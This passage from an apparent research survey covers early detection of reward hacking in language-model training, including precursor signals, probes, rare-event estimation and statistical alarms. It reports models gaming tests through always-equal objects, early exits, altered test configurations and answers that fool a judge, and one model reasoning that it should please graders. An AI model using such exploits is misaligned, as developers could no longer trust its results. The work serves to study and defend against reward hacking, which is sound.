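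- *Restricted loss* is the error that remains when they keep only the part of the network's output at those five frequencies. It falls as the method for adding angles starts to work.
- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies and keep everything else. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

These measures revealed three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the general method, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it discarded the memorised answers, and its loss on unseen pairs dropped. Restricted loss had therefore begun to improve about 8,000 epochs before any improvement was visible in the answers.

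If exploits developed in this way, internal measurements could give a very long warning, but Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network. Nobody watching at epoch 3,000 would have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to track, out of about 3.8 million combinations. The researchers also measured how strongly the network's weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which does not require knowing which ones, but that measure rose sharply only in the last phase. They say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

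Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole field. In nearly all the demonstrations they reviewed, researchers analysed the completed mechanism before looking for signs of it in saved checkpoints. They also note that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large language model training.

### A test of the progress measures

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether such measures give advance notice on a different task. A network had to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard when the pairs are laid out in a grid, so Lin and Wang could build a restricted loss from the rule without examining the trained network.

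Even so, the measure gave very little warning. In the four runs analysed, restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen pairs. In one run the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs until about epoch 9,600. Two other measures gave no better warning. The total change in the weights levelled off early in training, and the network's internal signal for the correct rule appeared only at about the time its answers improved.

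Lin and Wang got a much earlier signal by disturbing the training. They saved the full state of a run, made ten copies and, for 500 epochs, changed each copy's weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the network's weights. They then restored the normal setting and recorded when each copy began to generalise. The size of changes made early in the run had no consistent effect. From about epoch 5,000, larger increases in weight decay reliably made generalisation come sooner, and larger decreases made it come later. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed run reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs.

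The test is still not a usable alarm, because Lin and Wang had to train a copy until it generalised to learn how much sooner or later it would do so. By then the developer of a real model would already have seen the change the test was meant to predict. They also needed runs with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs they screened on this task qualified, and they used 30 of them.

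A measure that needs no knowledge of the mechanism could be more practical. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into the final layer, which gives the answer, and the earlier layers, which turn the input into an internal representation. It measures how easily a simple classifier could separate the categories using that representation. On three tasks known for grokking, including addition with remainders, the representation improved gradually throughout the plateau. The final layer was slower to generalise because it had overfitted the training examples.

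Chou and colleagues also used these measures to re-examine earlier reports of grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found that an unusual training set-up had damaged the network's representation in the early epochs, which made the later improvement look like delayed generalisation. Their method requires labelled examples, so a developer using it for exploits would need inputs sorted by whether they lead to the behaviour, and these are hard to prepare for an exploit that nobody has seen.

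Reinforcement learning also differs from grokking in that an exploit has to appear in a rollout before a reward can strengthen it, unless it spreads from other prompts, as switching tools did in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles. In grokking, the training examples and weight decay can build up a general method for thousands of epochs before it affects the answers to unseen questions.

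## Signals that rise before the exploit appears

A panel of 64 outputs will usually miss an exploit while it is rare, and by the time the exploit is common, it may be close to dominating. Developers would therefore like to find a precursor, a measurable change in the model that comes before the exploit is common in its outputs.

A good precursor would rise early enough for someone to act and stay low in runs that never exploit the reward. It would also add information to a plain count of exploits, which reward variance within groups of rollouts does not do. Developers would need to be able to measure it during the run, unlike the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues built from a finished network.

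### The same questions at every checkpoint

Beigi and colleagues make the most detailed case for a precursor. They questioned every checkpoint about the same finished programs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The test software had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

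The fixed set contains correct programs, partly correct ones that pass the incomplete tests, exploits and ordinary failures. At each checkpoint, the model read a problem and a program, without test results, and answered three questions. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every answer from 0 to 5.

| Component | Question to the model | Step at which the score passes 0.25 |
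|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Does this program solve the problem? | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited set of tests accept it? | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | How could it pass the tests while failing the task? | 103 |

The researchers combine the three components into one number:

joint score = share of the fixed exploits on which the model scores at least 4 for all three components

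For the always-equal object, the model would have to state clearly whether the program solves the problem, predict that the tests will accept it, and explain that every comparison will succeed.

Beigi and colleagues define onset as the first checkpoint at which the exploit rate is at least 25% for two evaluations in a row. Onset came at about step 164, and the joint score had passed 0.35 at about step 124, a lead time of 40 steps. In general, onset was about 20 steps away when the joint score was 0.55 and more than 60 steps away when it was 0.15.

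Both numbers rise during training, so the joint score might only repeat what the exploit rate already shows. To test this, the researchers took 200 checkpoints from before onset and grouped them by current exploit rate and joint score. The table gives the average exploit rate 20 steps later.

| Exploit rate now | Low joint score | Medium joint score | High joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
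| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with few exploits and a high joint score went on to exploit the reward more than checkpoints with many exploits and a low joint score. This is the best evidence that the questions provide information that counting exploits does not.

### How early a plain count would have warned

The 40-step lead is measured to the point where exploitation becomes frequent, not to the first exploit. In the sorting example from Beigi and colleagues, the model already returns the always-equal object at step 40, which is 84 steps before the joint score passes 0.35.

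A rough calculation suggests that exploits were no longer rare at step 124 either. The exploit rate was 25% at step 164 and about 40% at step 180, so its log-odds were rising by about 0.043 per step. If they had risen that fast since step 124, the exploit rate then would have been about 6%, and a panel of 64 samples would have contained three or four exploits on average. The true rate may have been lower, because the log-odds may have risen faster before step 164. Still, a developer who counted exploits might have had much the same warning without asking any questions.

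The table of low exploit rates only partly addresses this objection, because its first row covers everything under 5%, and a checkpoint at 4.9% is far closer to take-off than one at 0.1%. Such variation within a row could explain some of the difference between the columns. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints provide fewer than 200 independent tests.

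The threshold of 0.35 is another weak point. Beigi and colleagues call it descriptive, meaning it describes curves they had already seen. They report the same order of events for nearby thresholds, but the length of the warning depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.55 would have given a developer about 20 steps of warning, while one of 0.15 would have triggered an alarm at roughly the level of an honest model.

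### When the reward changes during a run

Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens to the joint score when exploitation is no longer rewarded. At about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40% and the joint score was 0.74, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards.

With the true reward, the exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the joint score stayed at about 0.73. With random rewards, the joint score fell to about 0.15 over 70 steps. After 80 steps with the true reward, the researchers switched back to the flawed tests, and the exploit rate reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

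So a developer who repairs a reward and then sees a clean panel shouldn't assume that the model has lost the ability to exploit a similar flaw. But the exploit's quick return doesn't prove that the joint score measures this ability, because the model was still exploiting the reward in 3% of its outputs. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, an exploit goes from 3% to 25% in 24 steps, regardless of what the model can explain about it.

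The test also shows why the joint score is a poor alarm by itself. It measures what the model can explain rather than what it does, so it would have stayed above 0.35 through all 80 steps in which exploits were rare. A higher joint score also did not always mean a higher exploit rate when models were compared. At the end of training, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest joint score (0.82) but an exploit rate of only 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a joint score of 0.78 and an exploit rate of 65%.

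In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. The model moved to the remaining one and exploited it in 49% to 61% of outputs after 60 steps. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often. A developer saving a checkpoint every ten steps would have had one checkpoint at which to notice the rise.

### What the questions can miss

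All this evidence comes from programming, with three exploits the researchers knew in advance. They needed the complete tests to identify the exploits in the fixed set, and a developer without such tests would have to find and label examples by hand. Understanding a trick in a finished program is also easier than inventing one. The third question is how the program could pass despite failing the task, so a model that only gets better at explaining code might score higher.

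The scoring is fairly consistent, as the two judges agreed on 94% of the answers in an audit and people agreed with them on 92%. But under the scoring instructions, the judges reward an assessment for being clear and specific, not for being correct. At step 40, the model defended 82% of the fixed exploits as proper solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong. A developer who read the answers would see this change, but the score for correctness self-assessment might not reflect it.

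Asking the model questions revealed more than reading its reasoning during training. About a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from that reasoning. However, a capable model may recognise such questions as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows models doing this. In one example, the model reasons that it should choose what users want because graders will reward that choice.

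Højmark and colleagues, at the safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, therefore test the model's behavior instead of asking it questions. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compare how the copies behave. In one task, the model can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

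The late model's behaviour thus depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This dependence might be a precursor of many different exploits, and measuring it does not require knowing any of them. But Højmark and colleagues did not test whether it rises before a particular exploit does. Fine-tuning two copies of every checkpoint is also far more work than generating a panel.

### Estimating an exploit too rare to sample

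If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling can't distinguish such rates, because its estimate is almost always zero. The standard remedy, importance sampling, draws samples from a second model that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

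EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on programming exploits. It fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on exploitative solutions, without any reasoning before them. When this copy, called the donor, was free to reason before answering, it still produced exploits in about a third of cases. EleutherAI then used the donor's reasoning to test checkpoints of a separately trained copy:

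1. Take the opening words of the donor's reasoning on a problem.
2. Let the checkpoint continue from there and write a solution.
3. Run a program that determines whether the solution is an exploit.
4. Weight each exploit by how likely the checkpoint was to write that opening itself.

For *m* openings, the estimate is

estimated exploit rate = (1/*m*) × sum over all openings of *E* × *p*/*q*

where *E* is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the checkpoint writes the opening, and *q* is the probability that the donor writes it. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the checkpoint once in 100,000. An exploit that follows then counts as one thousandth of an exploit.

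EleutherAI compared the estimates with the rates it found by generating up to 64 ordinary solutions to each problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They came close only when ordinary sampling could already find exploits easily. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

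The formula is correct on average, but it fails in practice if the donor rarely writes the openings that precede most of the checkpoint's exploits. Suppose the donor nearly always begins by planning to cheat, while the checkpoint begins that way once in a million attempts and then always cheats. The checkpoint begins with ordinary reasoning in half its attempts and exploits in one of every 1,000 of those, so its true exploit rate is about 1 in 2,000. If the donor writes the ordinary opening only once in 1,000 attempts, a few hundred samples will almost never include an exploit that began that way, and the estimate will be about one in a million, or 500 times too low.

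In EleutherAI's experiment, exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate later. The group searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44.

This agrees with Beigi and colleagues' finding that the model at first defended its exploits as proper solutions. In both experiments, a signal based on deliberate cheating would have missed the start of exploitation, but it might still have warned of the stage when the exploit became a habit.

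### Predicting from the trend

An estimate can be far too low and still rise when the true rate rises. EleutherAI therefore fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether a kind of exploit would ever exceed 10% of outputs. It did in six of the 16 cases.

The group measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with slopes from two checkpoints and 1.00 with slopes from three.

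These results are less impressive than they look, because eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had trained on unrelated material and never learned to exploit anything. Only two came from the model that had trained on exploits. The six positive and ten negative cases form 60 pairs, 48 of which include a negative from the model trained on unrelated material. A method that could tell the two models apart, but predicted at random which exploits would spread, would rank those 48 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the remaining 12, for an expected AUC of 0.90. The perfect result also required ranking the other two negatives below all six positives, which would happen by chance once in 28 tries.

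The training was also easier to predict than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI tried reinforcement learning first, but Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits (*Investigating reward hacking*). The group then switched to supervised fine-tuning on finished examples of exploits. A model trained this way doesn't have to find an exploit by chance, so its exploit rate should rise more smoothly.

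EleutherAI also tracked the probability of written example exploits across checkpoints, measuring it straight after the prompt. The trend predicted no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 from two checkpoints and 0.45 from three. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers, so the probability of an answer without reasoning may be a poor guide to what it will do. For a reasoning model, written exploits on a panel probably need to include reasoning that the model itself might produce.

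Better estimators exist, but their designers tested them on finished models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful outputs more likely by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but they needed examples of harmful and harmless text to build the vector.

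*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event without any examples of it. The method adjusts the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a score for how close each output is to the event, and limits how far the copy moves from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on a small model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples once the copy was ready. That would be accurate enough to track an exploit as its probability rose from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. But many of the test events were as simple as a certain token appearing, and a developer would have to prepare a new copy for each checkpoint.

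### Signals inside the network

A developer can also read a model's activations directly. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the activations that correspond to their three components. These signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than those in the answers to the questions. Removing the directions lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding accuracy, so they seem to contribute to the behaviour. However, the researchers derived the directions from step 200, after exploitation had taken hold, so a developer at step 22 would not have had them.

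An accurate internal monitor may not give any lead time. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. At every checkpoint, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

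Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. The monitor's design may partly explain why it rarely gave early warning, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to the rate of harmful answers at the same checkpoint, not a later one. They also needed earlier runs that had gone wrong to calibrate it.

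Wu and Tang built their signal from pairs of everyday sentences that differed in whether somebody takes an illegitimate shortcut. The sentences were unrelated to programming, and the method needed no examples of exploits. The resulting direction distinguished exploits from other rollouts very well, and its average score stayed flat in runs without a loophole. When the model exploited the reward, the score rose along with the exploit rate, but not clearly before it.

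For simple exploits, a model's activations may add nothing to what a check of its output can detect. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, a very small model learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt. A classifier using activations from before the model began to write had an AUC of 0.57, close to guessing. Checking whether the output matched the wrong answer caught every case.

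Some signals are early only in that they appear before a response ends. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, could often detect exploitation while the model was still reasoning. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes an internal state that strengthens as attempts at a task fail and precedes an exploit in the same episode. A monitor can use such a signal to stop one bad output, but the signal is a precursor in training only if its average level rises across checkpoints before the exploit rate does.

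### A forecast from the starting model

The earliest possible warning would come before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 patterns, the researchers calculated

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

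Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the first pattern should become common sooner.

Lyu and colleagues define onset as a rise of 5 percentage points over the starting rate, sustained for two evaluations. A pattern reached onset in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so always had the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six of the 12. In later runs, the researchers recorded a predicted range of steps for onset in advance, and onset fell within that range all nine times that the predicted pattern came first.

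Deng and colleagues found that the starting exploit rate predicted onset poorly, but they compared different models and training recipes, while Lyu and colleagues kept both largely the same. The patterns were also unnaturally common. They appeared in only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses, too few for any to spread, so the researchers added them to an earlier round of fine-tuning. The forecast covers only the first exploit, which in several runs was later replaced by a different pattern that the judge accepted more often.

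### What each method must know in advance

| Method | What the developer must already have | Evidence of early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about fixed programs (Beigi and colleagues) | Examples of the exploits, with the true reward to label them | 40 steps before a 25% exploit rate |
| Importance sampling (EleutherAI) | Exploits to train a donor, and a program that recognises them | Trend predicted which would spread, in an easy test |
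| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | A list of patterns and the judge's response to each | Named the first exploit in 12 of 12 runs |
| Seven directions in the activations (Nghiem and colleagues) | Earlier runs that went wrong | Median lead of zero, for general misalignment |
| Shortcut direction (Wu and Tang) | Ordinary sentences about shortcuts | Rises with the exploit rate |
| Opposite beliefs about the grader (Højmark and colleagues) | A choice on which the grader and the developers might disagree | Rises during training, lead not measured |

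There is evidence that some methods give a signal that rises before the exploit appears, but all of them require the developer to describe the exploit beforehand. A developer who can do that can often close the loophole instead, and can certainly write a program to count the exploit in ordinary samples. So these methods are most valuable if known exploits help reveal unknown ones.

There is some evidence that internal directions built from known exploits can also detect new ones. When Beigi and colleagues left one family of exploits out while building their directions, the directions still detected the three components in that family, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.86. But all three families are ways of fooling the same test software, and an exploit the developer doesn't know about may have much less in common with the known ones.

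## How many samples, how many checkpoints, and when to raise an alarm

The early signals found so far depend on knowing the exploit beforehand, so developers still need ordinary samples to find new exploits. Premise 4 is that developers can tell an exploit from harmless change without too many false alarms. Whether they can depends on how many samples they generate, how often, and what result counts as an alarm.

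### The chance of seeing a rare exploit

If a model exploits the reward in a share *p* of its outputs, then for *n* independent samples

chance of seeing at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Exploit rate | 50 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 50 samples, a developer has about a 40% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. If *n* samples contain no exploit, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 4.7% for a panel of 64. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, an exploit at that rate would reach half of all outputs in about 30 steps.

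Researchers can measure the starting rate much more precisely by generating more samples. Before training, Deng and colleagues generated 1,024 solutions to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, which is as many rollouts as almost 4,000 steps of their default training. Their simulator needed a separate rate for every problem, whereas an alarm needs only the average across problems.

For a fixed number of samples, using many prompts is better than taking many samples per prompt. An exploit that works on 2% of prompts, and appears half the time on those, has an overall rate of 1%. With 64 randomly chosen prompts and one sample each, the chance of seeing it is 47%. With 16 prompts and four samples each, the chance falls to 26%, because most of the extra samples go to prompts where the exploit never works.

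### What reusing seeds costs

Under perfect coupling, each panel item has its own threshold and shows the exploit once the probability of exploiting on that prompt passes it. If that probability doesn't change between checkpoints, running the same 50 seeds at ten checkpoints gives the same 50 results ten times, and the chance of having seen an exploit that occurs in 1% of samples is still about 40%. Drawing 50 fresh samples at each checkpoint gives 500 independent samples and raises that chance to over 99%.

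Real text falls between these extremes because long answers diverge. The table uses a rough model in which some share of the panel items get an independent new result at each checkpoint and the rest repeat their last one.

| Share of items with a new result each time | Chance of seeing a 1% exploit in ten checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 0% (perfect coupling) | 39% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 100% (fresh samples) | 99% |

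Reusing seeds hurts detection less when the exploit is spreading quickly. If the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step from a starting rate of 0.1%, and the developer checks 50 samples every ten steps, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing it by step 30 with perfectly coupled seeds and a 79% chance with fresh ones. By step 40 the chances are 93% and 99%. Fixed seeds do worst when an exploit stays rare for hundreds of steps, which is also when the developer has the most time to act.

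Samples meant for finding rare exploits should use new prompts as well as new seeds, because resampling the same prompts can't reveal an exploit that works on none of them. If an exploit works on only 2% of prompts, a panel of 50 random prompts has a 36% chance of including none of that 2%.

Survey statisticians have studied the same choice for decades, because they must decide whether to interview the same people again. García-Luengo and Oña Casado (2011), in *The non-response in the change of mean and the sum of mean*, recommend the same sample for measuring change and a new one each time for measuring the sum of two surveys, which amounts to measuring their average. When everybody responds and the surveyor replaces a share *q* of the sample, their formulas are

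variance of the change ∝ (1 − ρ) / (1 − *q*ρ)

variance of the sum ∝ (1 + ρ) / (1 + *q*ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one person's answers in the two surveys. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and sets the variance with an entirely new sample to 1.

| Share of the sample replaced | Variance of the change | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Half | 0.33 | 1.29 |
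| All | 1 | 1 |

Replacing half the sample keeps most of the benefit of reuse for measuring change, while removing most of its drawback for measuring the average. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for tightly coupled images, but it might be nearer 0.2 for long texts that share little more than a prompt. At 0.2, reusing the whole sample would reduce the variance of the change by only 20%.

*Repeated sample surveys for monitoring population parameters*, a textbook chapter on environmental surveys, describes a supplemented panel, in which the surveyor returns to some locations every time and adds a new random set for each survey. This design suits a developer well because fixed-seed samples show how familiar behaviour changes, while fresh samples can reveal exploits that the fixed ones would keep missing.

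### How often to check

If an exploit takes off in about 20 steps, as in Prime Intellect's experiments, a developer who checks every 50 steps has a 60% chance of missing the whole rise. Checking every ten steps guarantees two checks during the rise, and checking every five steps guarantees four.

Prime Intellect also reports that, for words already in more than about 1% of texts, take-off came three to five steps earlier for each doubling of the starting rate. The rate therefore doubled about every three to five steps. If checks are ten steps apart, an exploit in 1% of texts at one check could be in 4% to 10% at the next.

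Checking more often doesn't have to take more samples. A developer could generate 250 fresh samples every 50 steps, or 50 every ten steps. For an exploit whose log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, checking every 50 steps has a 78% chance on average of finding an example at least 20 steps before the rate reaches half, but only a 20% chance if the checks fall at the worst times. Checking every ten steps has at least a 98% chance of finding one that early, regardless of timing, because there is always a check shortly before the 20-step cutoff, when the exploit is already fairly common.

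The developer can also save more checkpoints than they test. After an alarm, they can test a checkpoint halfway between the last clean one and the first bad one, then keep halving the gap. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that narrows down the onset in much the same way.

### An alarm for fixed seeds

When two checkpoints share a panel, the developer can ignore every item whose result stayed the same. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the items that changed. If the exploit rate has not moved, an item that changed is as likely to have started exploiting as to have stopped, so each one is like the toss of a fair coin:

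*p*-value = chance of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses

Here *b* is the number of items that started to exploit the reward and *c* is the number that stopped.

| Started | Stopped | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 4 | 13.3% |

The second and last rows have the same net rise of five exploits, but that rise is much weaker evidence in the last row, where many items changed in both directions.

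In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply this test to a similar problem, whether a compressed language model answers fewer questions correctly than the original. For a typical case, with about half the answers correct and 10% of results changing between the two models, they calculate that treating the two sets of scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

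Their experiments also show why a developer should not raise an alarm just because many results changed. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about 25,000 questions, then repeated the test on the same model. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed, depending on whether they also switched hardware or software. One compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the results without losing any accuracy. Another changed 9.0%, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. A drop that large would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

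Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they use compute but add no information. On one large test, the results for almost half the questions never changed over ten repeated runs. Without those questions, the test still kept over 85% of the changes that compression caused. A developer looking for exploits shouldn't copy this step, because almost no prompt produces an exploit before training, however often the developer repeats it. The rule would therefore remove the prompts on which an exploit might later appear.

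The paired test suits behaviour that is already present at a low rate, such as flattery or special cases for particular inputs. It is too slow for an obvious exploit that the model has never shown before. A fake `run_tests()` would have to appear in five of the panel's outputs to bring the *p*-value below 5%, but a developer who sees one has good reason to investigate.

### An alarm for fresh samples

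With fresh samples, the developer can add up evidence from one checkpoint to the next. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) describe a method for this, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. They wanted to replace a Bavarian system that compared hospitals' annual averages with a target, under which up to a year and a half could pass between a problem and a response.

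The method keeps a running score that never falls below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight of the latest sample)

To detect a rise in the exploit rate from 1% to 10%, the weights are

weight of an exploit = ln(0.10 / 0.01) = +2.30

weight of a clean sample = ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.095

One exploit therefore raises the score by as much as about 24 clean samples lower it. At an exploit rate of 1%, the score keeps returning to zero, while at 10% it climbs by an average of 0.14 per sample.

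The developer raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. To choose the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulate many sequences at the normal rate and record the highest score in each. They set the limit so that 5% of these highest scores exceed it, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 5,000 samples at an exploit rate of 1%, the limit is about 8. The table shows the average number of samples needed to pass that limit if the rate stays constant.

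| Actual exploit rate | Average number of samples before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94,000 |
| 2% | 4,400 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 10% | 55 |

Raising the alarm limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this trade-off for surgical results. Hubig and colleagues prefer to set the limit by the chance of a false alarm over a fixed number of cases, rather than by the average wait for one. The average is a poor guide because a few very long waits pull it up, and many false alarms come much sooner.

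The table also shows that the false alarm rate depends heavily on the normal rate. If the normal rate is really 2% instead of 1%, the developer should expect about one false alarm per 5,000 samples. An automatic detector could easily produce a 2% rate by wrongly flagging 2% of clean outputs. In that case the developer should recalculate the weights and the limit for the higher rate.

These calculations assume independent samples, so they don't apply to a fixed-seed panel. At a constant exploit rate of 1%, a panel of 50 has a 1.4% chance of containing three or more exploits. Under perfect coupling, those exploits would recur at every checkpoint and add at least 2.4 to the score each time, setting off a false alarm by the fourth. With 200 fresh samples, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.2%. A developer who wants to use fixed seeds in a cumulative sum has to simulate results that repeat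 across checkpoints as often as the panel's do.

Small samples are a problem for this method as well. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, it usually raised no alarm for hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year, even when their failure rate had risen. For one rare complication, the lowest possible limit was the weight of a single case, which gave false alarms about 15% of the time, although the target was at most 5%.

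### False alarms over a whole run

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run at each of 100 checkpoints, will produce up to five false alarms on average. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 100 tests, this requires a *p*-value below 0.05%, so at least 11 panel items must start to exploit the reward while none stop. On a panel of 50, the exploit rate would by then be at least 22%. If the developer also tests eight types of prompt separately, the requirement rises to 14 items.

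Generating more samples is a better response to a weak alarm than stopping the run. If at least ten of 300 fresh samples from the suspicious checkpoint contain exploits, the developer can treat the alarm as confirmed. This would happen about 0.1% of the time at a true exploit rate of 1%, 93% of the time at 5%, and almost always at 10%. Five false alarms per run would then require 1,500 extra samples, which is much less disruptive than five unnecessary stops.

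A panel with several types of prompt raises the further question of whether to combine them. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- *Pooling* counts all the changed items together. It is the most sensitive option if the problem affects every type.
- *Maximum drop* takes the type with the strongest evidence and uses simulation to allow for having picked the worst one. It works best if only one type is affected.
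- *Fisher's method* adds up the logarithms of the separate *p*-values, and its sensitivity lies between the other two.

In one experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. Pooling gave a *p*-value of 21%, but the other two methods gave about 1%, which suggests the drop was concentrated in particular tasks. An exploit that works only on programming prompts could escape a pooled test in the same way. Kübler and colleagues raise the alarm if any of the three *p*-values is below 5%, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%.

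Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model, instead of with the previous checkpoint, allows a slow rise to add up, although samples from the same seed are less tightly coupled. Around onset, the slowest exploit in Wang and colleagues' runs gained less than one percentage point every ten steps, which no test of neighbouring checkpoints on a small panel would detect.

### Calibrating on earlier runs

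The limits so far come from probability theory, but some alarms use indirect measurements that have no known normal range. Developers have to set the thresholds for those alarms from earlier runs, and the thresholds can be badly wrong if there are too few runs.

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a network to predict how a simulated Moon lander responds to its engines, and a planner used those predictions to choose actions. In some runs, the landings improved for hundreds of epochs and then became much worse, although the network's prediction error kept falling. The first version of the paper reported an internal measurement that tracked this rise and collapse, with a correlation of −0.71 across one run's checkpoints, and proposed using it to choose a good checkpoint without testing any landings.

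They later withdrew the claim. In further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79. They also set a threshold using 19 runs and applied it unchanged to 13 new ones, where it detected two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. Even with identical data, settings and seed, one run collapsed on one type of GPU while another stayed healthy on a different type.

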